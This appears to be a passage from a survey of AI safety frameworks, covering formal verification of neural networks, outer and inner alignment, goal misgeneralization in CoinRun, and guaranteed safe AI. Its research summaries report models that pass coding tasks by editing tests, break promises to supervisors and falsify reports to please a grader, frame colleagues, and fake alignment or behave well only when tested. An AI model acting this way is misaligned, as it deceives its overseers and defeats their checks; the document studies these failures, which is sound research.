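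Control changed less in its content than in the problems it was grouped with. In the gridworlds, safe interruptibility was a specification problem, because the reward function R gave the agent a reason to press the button that disabled interruption and the performance function R* did not. Two years later, *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop on the three categories at the leading machine learning conference ICLR, listed it under assurance. Both placements make sense, and Mallah's map had raised the same difficulty of classification by separating an agent's incentives from its operators' power over it.

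### Formal proof as a tool of robustness

Leike and colleagues left formal verification out of the gridworlds because they found it hard to express as a grid. But they agreed with Dijkstra about the limits of testing, and wanted to complement testing with proof and interpretability. The ICLR workshop's organizers listed verification under robustness and asked what role it could play there.

DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defined a bug as any behavior inconsistent with a system's specification. Its opening example was an image classifier that recognized a sloth with more than 99 percent confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, too small to see, the classifier was equally confident that the sloth was a race car.

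One of their methods, interval bound propagation, can prove that no change of a given size will do this. For example, a unit in a network might compute 2a − b from two pixels, where a is 0.5 and b is 0.2. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so the result lies between 2(0.4) − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2(0.6) − 0.1 = 1.1. The method uses that range to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and continues until it reaches the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "sloth" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no change of that size can alter the label.

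The ranges are often wider than necessary, because the method treats quantities that depend on the same pixel as if they varied independently. If a later unit subtracts a from itself, the answer is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Kohli and colleagues tightened such bounds with further constraints. Their approach was still "sound but incomplete", meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it may fail to prove something true.

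This is verification in the 2015 sense, where φ is the condition that no pixel changes by more than a set amount and ψ is the condition that the label stays the same. But ψ is now very modest. The original label doesn't have to be right, and the proof doesn't cover a rotated photograph or one with a sticker on it. Russell and colleagues had hoped to combine proofs about components into a proof about a whole agent. In the 2018 scheme, proof is one of several ways to make a model withstand disturbance, alongside better training and harder tests. This smaller role probably reflected what anyone could prove about a neural network at the time.

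### The attacker as a kind of disturbance

Kohli and colleagues also make the best case for putting attackers under robustness. They built artificial adversaries to search for situations where an agent fails, and within minutes found failures that random testing would have taken days to uncover or missed altogether. Some agents that on average navigated 3D mazes as well as people never reached the goal in certain very simple ones. No attacker had designed those mazes, and an agent could meet one by accident. Similarly, a proven bound on pixel changes holds whether a dirty lens or an attacker caused the change.

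Still, the distinction between noise and an enemy matters even inside the gridworlds. In one room of the two-box world, chance places the reward, and the agent does well to find the better box and stick to it. In another, an enemy predicts the agent's choice from its past behavior and puts the reward in the other box. The enemy can exploit any predictable pattern, so the agent has to choose at random. Rainbow learned to walk into the wall until a random exploratory move sent it left or right, which worked until the training schedule had reduced the rate of such moves to 1 percent. A2C, which can learn to act at random, solved all three rooms almost perfectly.

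*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the cleverhans blog, had argued that testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional uses of machine learning, but that a security guarantee also requires verification that covers unusual inputs, because an attacker will look for them.

Other parts of security don't look like disturbances. A thief who copies a trained model leaves the original working perfectly, so the system has nothing to withstand, though the 2015 survey's question about unauthorized access plainly applies. Poisoned training data is hard to classify for a different reason. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) described misspecification as a gap between the ideal and design specifications and attributed it to a mistake by the designer. An outsider who plants false examples in the data opens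 the same gap, but the designer may have made no mistake, and the remedy is to control who can alter the data. Someone drawing up a threat model would think of such an outsider, but the three categories give no particular reason to.

### Use since 2018

For a few years the scheme was a common way to introduce the field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, used it to sort research published between 1985 and 2019. They put fairness, value alignment and reward hacking under specification; distributional shift and safe exploration under robustness; and interpretability, privacy and interruptibility under assurance. Interpretability accounted for more of the field's growth than any other topic. Verification doesn't appear in their results because they couldn't find search terms that reliably picked out the relevant papers.

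Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought the categories to policymakers in a series of briefs called "Key Concepts in AI Safety". The briefs define assurance much more narrowly than DeepMind does, as the ability of human operators to easily analyze and understand a system. This definition includes monitoring but not enforcement, so the briefs have no category for the off switch.

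Kenton and colleagues noted that the 2018 post took its examples from video games and gridworlds and did not focus on language. They kept its account of misspecification and applied it to language models, where the specification includes the training data and the training process as well as any reward function.

In 2026 the scheme's terms were still in use, though the scheme itself no longer was. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists specification and robustness problems as part of the "classical" framing of AI safety, alongside scalable oversight and safe exploration from the 2016 list. The survey pairs safety with robustness and security with privacy, on the grounds that each pair shares defenses. Security is therefore a named category again, as it was in 2015. The word had also returned in the title of DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

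Google DeepMind no longer groups its safety work under the three headings. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described two years of research by its AGI safety and alignment team under headings such as agent control, interpretability, amplified oversight and alignment evaluations. Much of this work would have counted as assurance in 2018. Amplified oversight addresses specification, because it aims to help people give good feedback to systems more capable than they are. None of the headings is mainly about robustness to unfamiliar conditions.

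## Outer and inner alignment (2019)

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explained how an agent trained on a correct reward function might still come to pursue something else. Training searches the possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that score well. The network it finds may itself work by searching, for instance by comparing several plans and choosing the best. Such a network needs a standard for "best", and no programmer wrote one. Training keeps whatever standard leads to high scores, which may differ from the one the programmers used to calculate them.

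### A search that finds a searcher

Hubinger and colleagues used the term "base objective" for the criterion used to train a system. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the agent's expected total reward. They called a trained network that runs its own search a "mesa-optimizer", taking "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Its "mesa-objective" is the criterion it uses to rank its options. Outer alignment is a match between what the programmers want and the base objective, and inner alignment is a match between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

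Two formulas summarize the relation:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for its behavior with those parameters. In the first formula, training picks the parameters whose behavior scores highest on the base objective. In the second, the network behaves in the way that scores highest on its mesa-objective. Training never compares the two objectives directly, so two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they act alike during training.

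A network is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every situation it may encounter later. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to a door or, just as skillfully, to the red objects.

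Hubinger and colleagues also described a robot that cleans well in training but has learned the objective of sweeping a dusty floor. If it later gets a way to scatter the dust, it will do so and sweep again. Russell and Norvig's robot vacuum behaved similarly, dumping its dirt because its designers had rewarded it for collecting dirt, but the cause was different. A reward for collecting dirt encourages dumping, so the fault in Russell and Norvig's robot is one of outer alignment. If a robot scatters dust after being trained with a reward for a clean floor, the fault is one of inner alignment, because that reward does not encourage scattering.

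Training could also produce a network that follows fixed habits and never searches. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to become more likely as tasks became more varied, and illustrated this with a simple model. They measured "optimization power" in bits, where each bit cuts the set of candidate behaviors in half. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each requiring different behavior, and that it costs f(x) bits to find a network capable of x bits of search. The total for each situation is then

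(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and a network capable of 10 bits of search uses 400 of it. If there are 10 kinds of situation, habits alone provide 100 bits for each kind, while the searching network provides 60 + 10 = 70. If there are 100 kinds, habits provide 10 bits for each and the searching network provides 6 + 10 = 16. The searching network provides more once there are more than 40 kinds.

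*Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledged that its model makes many questionable assumptions. It expressed confidence that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers, but noted that checking a given network would be hard, since researchers had no precise general definition of an optimizer and could see little of what happened inside the network. Its greatest concern was deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such a system would look well aligned for as long as that served its purpose.

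### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a failure of this general kind in the video game CoinRun, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen, so a program generates as many levels as researchers need.

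Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization because the agents' skills, but not their goal, carried over to the new levels.

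An agent that ignores the coin still hits it fairly often by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference.

The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted. But an agent learns only from the rewards it receives, and in every training level it received the same 10 points whether it headed for the coin or for the right-hand end. The reward function does distinguish the two goals when the coin is somewhere else, but the agent never trained on such a level. Which goal it learned therefore depended on the network's own biases. Langosco and colleagues suggested that training tends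 to favor a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. The agent was no longer learning during the test, so its low scores could not correct it.

The researchers addressed the problem by changing the training levels while keeping the reward the same. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agent could then find it anywhere in the level. A small amount of variety isn't always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and those agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region. Designers also have to know what to vary, which the CoinRun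 researchers did because they had created the problem on purpose.

Developers can detect this failure, unlike reward hacking, by continuing to measure reward after training. The CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward function it was trained on, whereas the boat that moved back and forth over one arrow scored well on its reward function.

Langosco and colleagues did not claim to have found a mesa-optimizer. Their agent may have moved right out of habit, without any internal search. The experiment therefore establishes inner misalignment only if the 2019 definition is loosened so that a system's goal is whatever its behavior reliably tends toward.

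### CoinRun in the 2015 scheme

If the requirement is that the agent collect the coin, the agent violates it in the test levels, so the failure could belong to verification. Russell and colleagues gave this reading some support by listing under verification the unsolved problem of making sure that what an agent learns will meet its designers' criteria in real use. Hubinger and colleagues considered a training process that would prove things about each network as it chose among them, though they thought such methods were out of reach.

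But a verification theorem guarantees ψ only when the environment assumption φ is true. If φ places the coin at the right-hand end, the agent's failure when the coin is moved doesn't refute the theorem. It counts as a verification failure only if the designers had claimed that the agent would find the coin anywhere. That claim was false, so nobody could have proved it, and a few test levels would have exposed it.

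The failure fits validity more closely. Moving the coin made the assumption φ false, and the agent then violated the requirement ψ, as the robot vacuum did when it sat idle while dust settled.

One objection is that nobody wrote φ down. The training levels had many features in common and only some of them mattered, so an engineer who reconstructs φ afterward can find a false assumption behind almost any failure. This is a fair criticism of how useful the category is before a failure, but it doesn't make the classification wrong.

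The requirement can be just as unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about color or shape, which training had not required them to decide.

A more radical view is that CoinRun belongs to neither category, because the 2015 scheme assumes a goal that designers wrote down. Russell and colleagues had in mind agents built from separate modules, including one that holds a utility function an engineer can read. CoinRun's designers wrote a reward function and trained a network with it, but the network need not contain that function, and if the network has a goal, nobody specified it.

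This is a good description of what is new about trained agents, but CoinRun can still be read as a validity problem within the scheme. The theorem in the 2015 document is about behavior, so it applies to an agent with a written goal, an agent with a learned goal and a thermostat with no goal at all.

Validity does not distinguish competent failures from incompetent ones. It covers both the CoinRun agent, which completed the level expertly but went to the wrong place, and the gridworld agents that blundered into lava when the bridge moved, since φ was false and ψ was violated in both cases. Langosco and colleagues argued that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is more dangerous, because the agent can use all its abilities to reach a bad outcome, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

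They also proposed a way to tell the two apart. It compares the explanation that an agent was heading for a particular place with the explanation that it was a "device" with fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. They tried this on paths they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal when the path led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when the path mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

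### Models that follow the grader

Language models present a harder version of the CoinRun problem. In training, an automated process called a grader scores a model's answers. If the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a model that does what they intend will behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

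The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated two sets of fake memos, news articles and academic papers, thousands of documents in all. In the first set, the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the second, these preferences were swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. If the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

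Telling a model what the grader wants would have been easier, but models can recognize that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. It identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They attributed this to the model's training, not to the method.

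They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then break the promise to finish the job. The fake documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
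|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a task that gave it an incentive to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while conflicts between other authorities changed much less. The trend was strong in some sets and uncertain in others.

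Training that rewards cheating also had a large effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

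The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The fake documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that varies in degree with the situation, so a model might follow the grader in coding tasks and behave differently in ordinary conversation.

These results are awkward for both schemes. A model that pursues the grader's approval is almost perfectly inner aligned if the base objective is what training measured, but inner misaligned if the base objective is the honest behavior that the grader was supposed to measure. In the 2015 scheme, the difficulty is that the task was identical in both columns of the table, so no assumption about the task environment can explain why the late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time in one and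 9 percent in the other. An engineer would have to extend φ to cover what the model believes.

### When cheating spreads

Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Reading the documents alone did not cause the misbehavior.

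Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on four open models, because outsiders have no access to Anthropic's model or its training environments. When they used about 70,000 synthetic documents and gave no hints in the instructions, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Misaligned in the "Frame Colleague" test |
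|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

That one test accounts for most of the increase in the overall scores. The researchers also trained comparison models the same way but with the cheats disabled. The 32B model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for the 7B model was less clear, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned.

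Other results from Golechha and colleagues conflicted with Anthropic's. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with hints in the instructions, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but became less misaligned. Cheating can evidently lead to other kinds of misbehavior, but the researchers could not produce this effect reliably.

When cheating learned in training spreads to other misconduct, an outer failure causes an inner one. The training environments rewarded cheating, which is a fault in the base objective, but they did not reward the model for framing a colleague. Fixing the graders might therefore prevent both problems, which would be unexpected if outer and inner alignment were cleanly separate.

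### Is the split a good plan?

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) argued against using the split as a strategy, which would mean finding an objective that captures what people want, training the system on it, and making the system care about that objective alone.

Turner argued that success at the last step would itself be a mistake. Suppose designers who want diamonds train an agent to maximize how many diamonds a clever judge expects from its plans. An agent that fully adopts this objective pursues high estimates from the judge rather than diamonds. It will look for plans that fool the judge, so the designers need a judge that a superhuman agent can't fool. Turner was 95 percent confident that any such objective would have exploitable errors.

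Turner preferred to think of reward as a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws. Rewards matter for the habits and values they leave behind. Turner pointed out that people don't simply pursue whatever activates the reward circuits in their brains, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. Human values are therefore failures of inner alignment, and they are also the only human-compatible values anyone has ever seen develop.

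Turner's imagined opponent reasonably replied that designers control a reward function far more directly than they control what a network learns from it, and that an imperfect objective can still be useful if it is harder to exploit than the alternatives. Turner accepted that rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad behavior is sensible, and that rewarding a chess program for winning works well. He considered the evidence from human values modest, at about one bit, which is enough to double the odds.

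The CoinRun remedy fits Turner's view, since the researchers fixed the agent's goal by changing its experience and left the reward function, which was already sound, unchanged. The o3 results support him in showing the danger of a model that pursues a high grade, but they count against his argument that agents probably wouldn't end up mainly pursuing reward. The late version of o3 moved closer to doing that, although Højmark and colleagues measured only how strongly the grader influenced it compared with a few other authorities.

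Turner's argument is weaker against using the split to diagnose failures. We can still distinguish the boat's failure from the CoinRun agent's by asking whether the training reward would have scored the bad action highly. Paul Christiano, who helped write the 2016 list of accident problems, took a middle position in an interview that Turner quotes. He doubted that anyone can look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another inner, and he mostly used the terms for the two-step strategy.

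### Do networks have goals to align?

The distinction also assumes that a trained network has a goal definite enough to compare with the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they were assuming a network that searches would have a coherent objective, and said this assumption needed more work. Turner expected networks to learn many values, each active only in some situations, much as people care about family, art and coffee without reducing them to one value.

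The CoinRun experiments give grounds for doubt. To test whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the network has two outputs, one that chooses moves and one, called the critic, that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the network had learned different substitutes for the coin, so no single goal describes the whole agent.

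A defender can reply that a goal need only predict behavior. The goal "move right", unlike "move to the wall", predicted that the character would pass through the wall. Højmark and colleagues similarly defined reward-seeking by how much behavior changes with beliefs about the grader, a definition that requires neither search nor a single goal inside the network. This reply preserves the practical distinction between a system that fails through incompetence and one that competently does the wrong thing, but it abandons much of the 2019 theory, in which a mesa-objective was something the network actually used to choose its actions.

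Even a system with a clear goal could fail in ways that neither outer nor inner alignment covers. The two terms relate what designers want, what training rewards and what the system pursues. A thief who copies the system changes none of these, and neither does someone who sends a well-aligned car a false warning of ice. The definitions also leave out whether people can control a system once it is in use. Researchers could stop the CoinRun agent whenever they liked. An agent with the same wrong goal and the ability to prevent them from stopping it would be no more misaligned by these definitions, so designers who want corrigibility have to pursue it separately.

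## Guaranteed safe AI and the return of formal verification (2024 to 2026)

If nobody can be sure what goal a trained network has, one option is to check what it does instead of relying on its goal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that an AI system should act only when a separate program has established that the system, or each of its outputs, meets a stated safety standard. The network itself can remain opaque. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the three people who wrote the 2015 document, are among the paper's 17 authors.

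They argued that testing alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They cited bridge building as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

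### The 2015 theorem as three components

The proposal takes the form φ → ψ from the 2015 document and turns each part into something that engineers have to build.

| Component | Part of φ → ψ | For a drug-dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model | φ | How a patient's blood pressure responds to the drug |
| Safety specification | ψ | Blood pressure must not fall below a set level |
| Verifier | The implication | A program that proves the agent respects the limit if the world model is right |

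In 2015, φ and ψ were mainly a way to explain how a verified system can still fail. In guaranteed safe AI, they are components, written as documents that outsiders can read. A regulator could dispute the blood pressure limit, for example, which is hard when the standard exists only in a company's training data.

The world model allows proofs about the consequences of an agent's actions. An engineer can prove that a dosing agent never commands more than a maximum rate without knowing anything about the human body, because the claim concerns only the agent's output. To prove that no patient's blood pressure will fall too low, the engineer also needs a model of how bodies respond to the drug.

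A world model can also represent uncertainty, by assigning probabilities where there is good evidence for them. Where nobody can estimate a probability, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, the model can list the possibilities, and the proof must hold for all of them. For example, if a nurse might answer an alarm in one minute or in twenty, and the hospital doesn't know how often each happens, the verifier must show that the patient is safe either way. Dalrymple and colleagues recommended this approach for human behavior because they doubted that a model of people could be both accurate and easy to interpret.

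### Levels of rigor

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
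| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2 of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level the verifier may still work by searching for failures, but it can calculate how much it has not covered. At level 9 it provides an upper limit on the probability of failure.

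A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level elsewhere. A level 10 proof based on a level 1 world model (a trained simulator that nobody can inspect) guarantees only that the agent behaves well in the simulator. Engineers can still mix levels within one system, such as by modeling the sensors rigorously and the people nearby more loosely. A cap on the infusion rate comes close to the top level for world models, since it holds regardless of what the patient's body does.

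### A guarantee for one patient

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to give a drug that lowers blood pressure. (The numbers here are invented.) According to the world model, pressure falls by at most 4 points a minute while the drug is running and doesn't fall while it is off. The specification requires that pressure never drop below 65. A neural network chooses the doses, but a few lines of ordinary code turn the drug off for the next minute whenever the reading is below 70.

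The proof works like the assertion in the infusion pump's main loop. Suppose pressure is at least 66 at the start of a minute. If it is 70 or more, it can fall by at most 4, so it will still be at least 66 a minute later. If it is between 66 and 70, the drug is off and pressure doesn't fall. If a patient's pressure starts at 66 or above, it therefore never drops below 66, whatever doses the network outputs.

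Now suppose the world model is sometimes wrong, perhaps because the patient starts to bleed, but the probability of this is at most ε in any minute. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that the specification then holds for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and treatment lasts a day, n is 1,440 and the guarantee is about 87 percent. The patient may be much safer than that, since an error in the model need not cause harm. But to guarantee 99.9 percent for the day, the hospital would need an ε of about 1 in 1.4 million.

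No proof can supply ε, so the hospital has to estimate it from the records of past patients, who may not resemble the next one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore wanted a monitor that compares the world model with what happens and hands over to a simple backup system when the two disagree. They also suggested approving a system for only a limited time. In this example the guarantee for a single hour is 99.4 percent, but over 24 such hours it falls back to 87 percent unless the hourly review catches a model that has stopped being accurate.

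### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI agent act only within proven limits. Frontier AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would then search for the proofs. The aim was to show the approach working in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

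Dalrymple also had a political aim. He thought rival AI developers might agree to use superhuman systems only inside such safeguards, if the research took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems provided more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had canceled the phase of the program meant to develop specialized machine learning because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had replaced him as director and he had become an adviser. Her revised plan of that month, *Safeguarded AI*, reported that the £18 million set aside for the machine learning work had gone to tools for modeling and proof.

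The agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan was based on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had proved false. Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

By December 2026 the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027.

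This is a move toward problems where φ and ψ are relatively easy to write. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of the power grid or other infrastructure. A firewall runs on a machine that people designed, and its specification can state which messages may pass. There was a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military project in which verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The systems attacked included a crewed helicopter.

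Success with firewalls would make AI systems easier to contain, but it wouldn't show that anyone can prove a trained controller safe in the physical world. An earlier project that ARIA describes gives some idea of the work involved. To write φ for just one kind of business, pharmaceutical supply chains, its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models.

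### What anyone can prove about a neural network

An annual competition tests programs that verify neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The program has to prove that the first condition guarantees the second, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven.

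The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It tightens the limits used in interval bound propagation by expressing them as formulas in the inputs. If the limits are still too wide to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases and tries each one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its creators built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

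The 94 percent rate can't be generalized to all questions about AI, because the participants vote on which sets of problems go into the main track and the networks are small by current standards. The largest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and is used in only 18 problems. A more typical set concerns networks that calculate how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 artificial neurons and five inputs.

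Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. The organizers included problems from six image classifiers whose developers had trained them for provable robustness. One classifies about 84 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66 percent of the photographs, the verifier could prove that the answer is correct and stays correct if each pixel changes by up to 2/255, about the size of the change that made a classifier label DeepMind's sloth a race car. A similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large classifies 57 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove that robustness for only 35 percent.

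Language is harder still, because nobody has a formula for all the sentences that mean the same thing. One set of problems concerns tiny networks that recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, or is asking a medical question. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers reword the sentence in several ways, draw a box around the lists, and use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, or rewordings whose lists fall outside the box.

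The competition also lacks the checkable proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues required. Contestants have to supply their counterexamples, but when they report that a property holds, the judges have no proof to inspect. Proofs matter because verifiers have bugs. The program in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues named compulsory proofs as a long-term goal.

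### What cheaper proof changes

Formal proof has long taken a lot of work for ordinary software too. Ammann noted that it has scaled poorly to larger systems, while AI agents now write code faster than anyone can verify it. The success of her program depends on whether AI can also do much of the proving.

In 2024, when proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialist labor, Dalrymple and colleagues also bet that AI could find the proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a human-written program of a few hundred lines can check it. People also vouch for the checker's soundness, so no system has to prove its own soundness and run into the Löbian obstacle.

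Easier proof greatly simplifies verification but doesn't make validity any easier to establish. A mathematical claim can be easy to state and hard to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians understood it for centuries before anyone could prove it, and it assumes nothing about the physical world. For the dosing agent, the proof is easier than determining whether blood pressure can fall by more than 4 points in a minute and whether 65 is a safe limit. Those are medical questions, and a faster prover doesn't help settle them. Ammann made the same point about her own program. As proof gets easier, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit those with particular care.

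If proofs become easier to produce, even more may depend on ψ. Dalrymple argued in the 2025 interview that AI systems would find a proof checker much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the proof, but an AI system can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out. If the specification for a firewall requires only that no unauthorized message pass, a firewall that blocks every message satisfies it.

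Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticizing them and looking for cases in which two drafts disagree. For example, if one draft forbids any blood pressure below 65 and another allows it for up to a minute, an AI system could describe a patient who would be better off under the second rule. A doctor would still have to decide which rule the hospital should use.

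### Can anyone supply φ and ψ?

Andrew Dickson and other critics doubt that people can write these parts well enough for the guarantee to mean much. They argue that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately and that harm has no precise definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues conceded part of the first point. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells. They replied that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when knowledge is poor. This keeps the guarantee accurate but may make it too weak to use, since a hospital, for example, would be unlikely to accept a guarantee of 87 percent.

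They also argued that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one way of doing harm, whereas their definition requires the world model to cover every effect that bears on the specification. The attacker's understanding might also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

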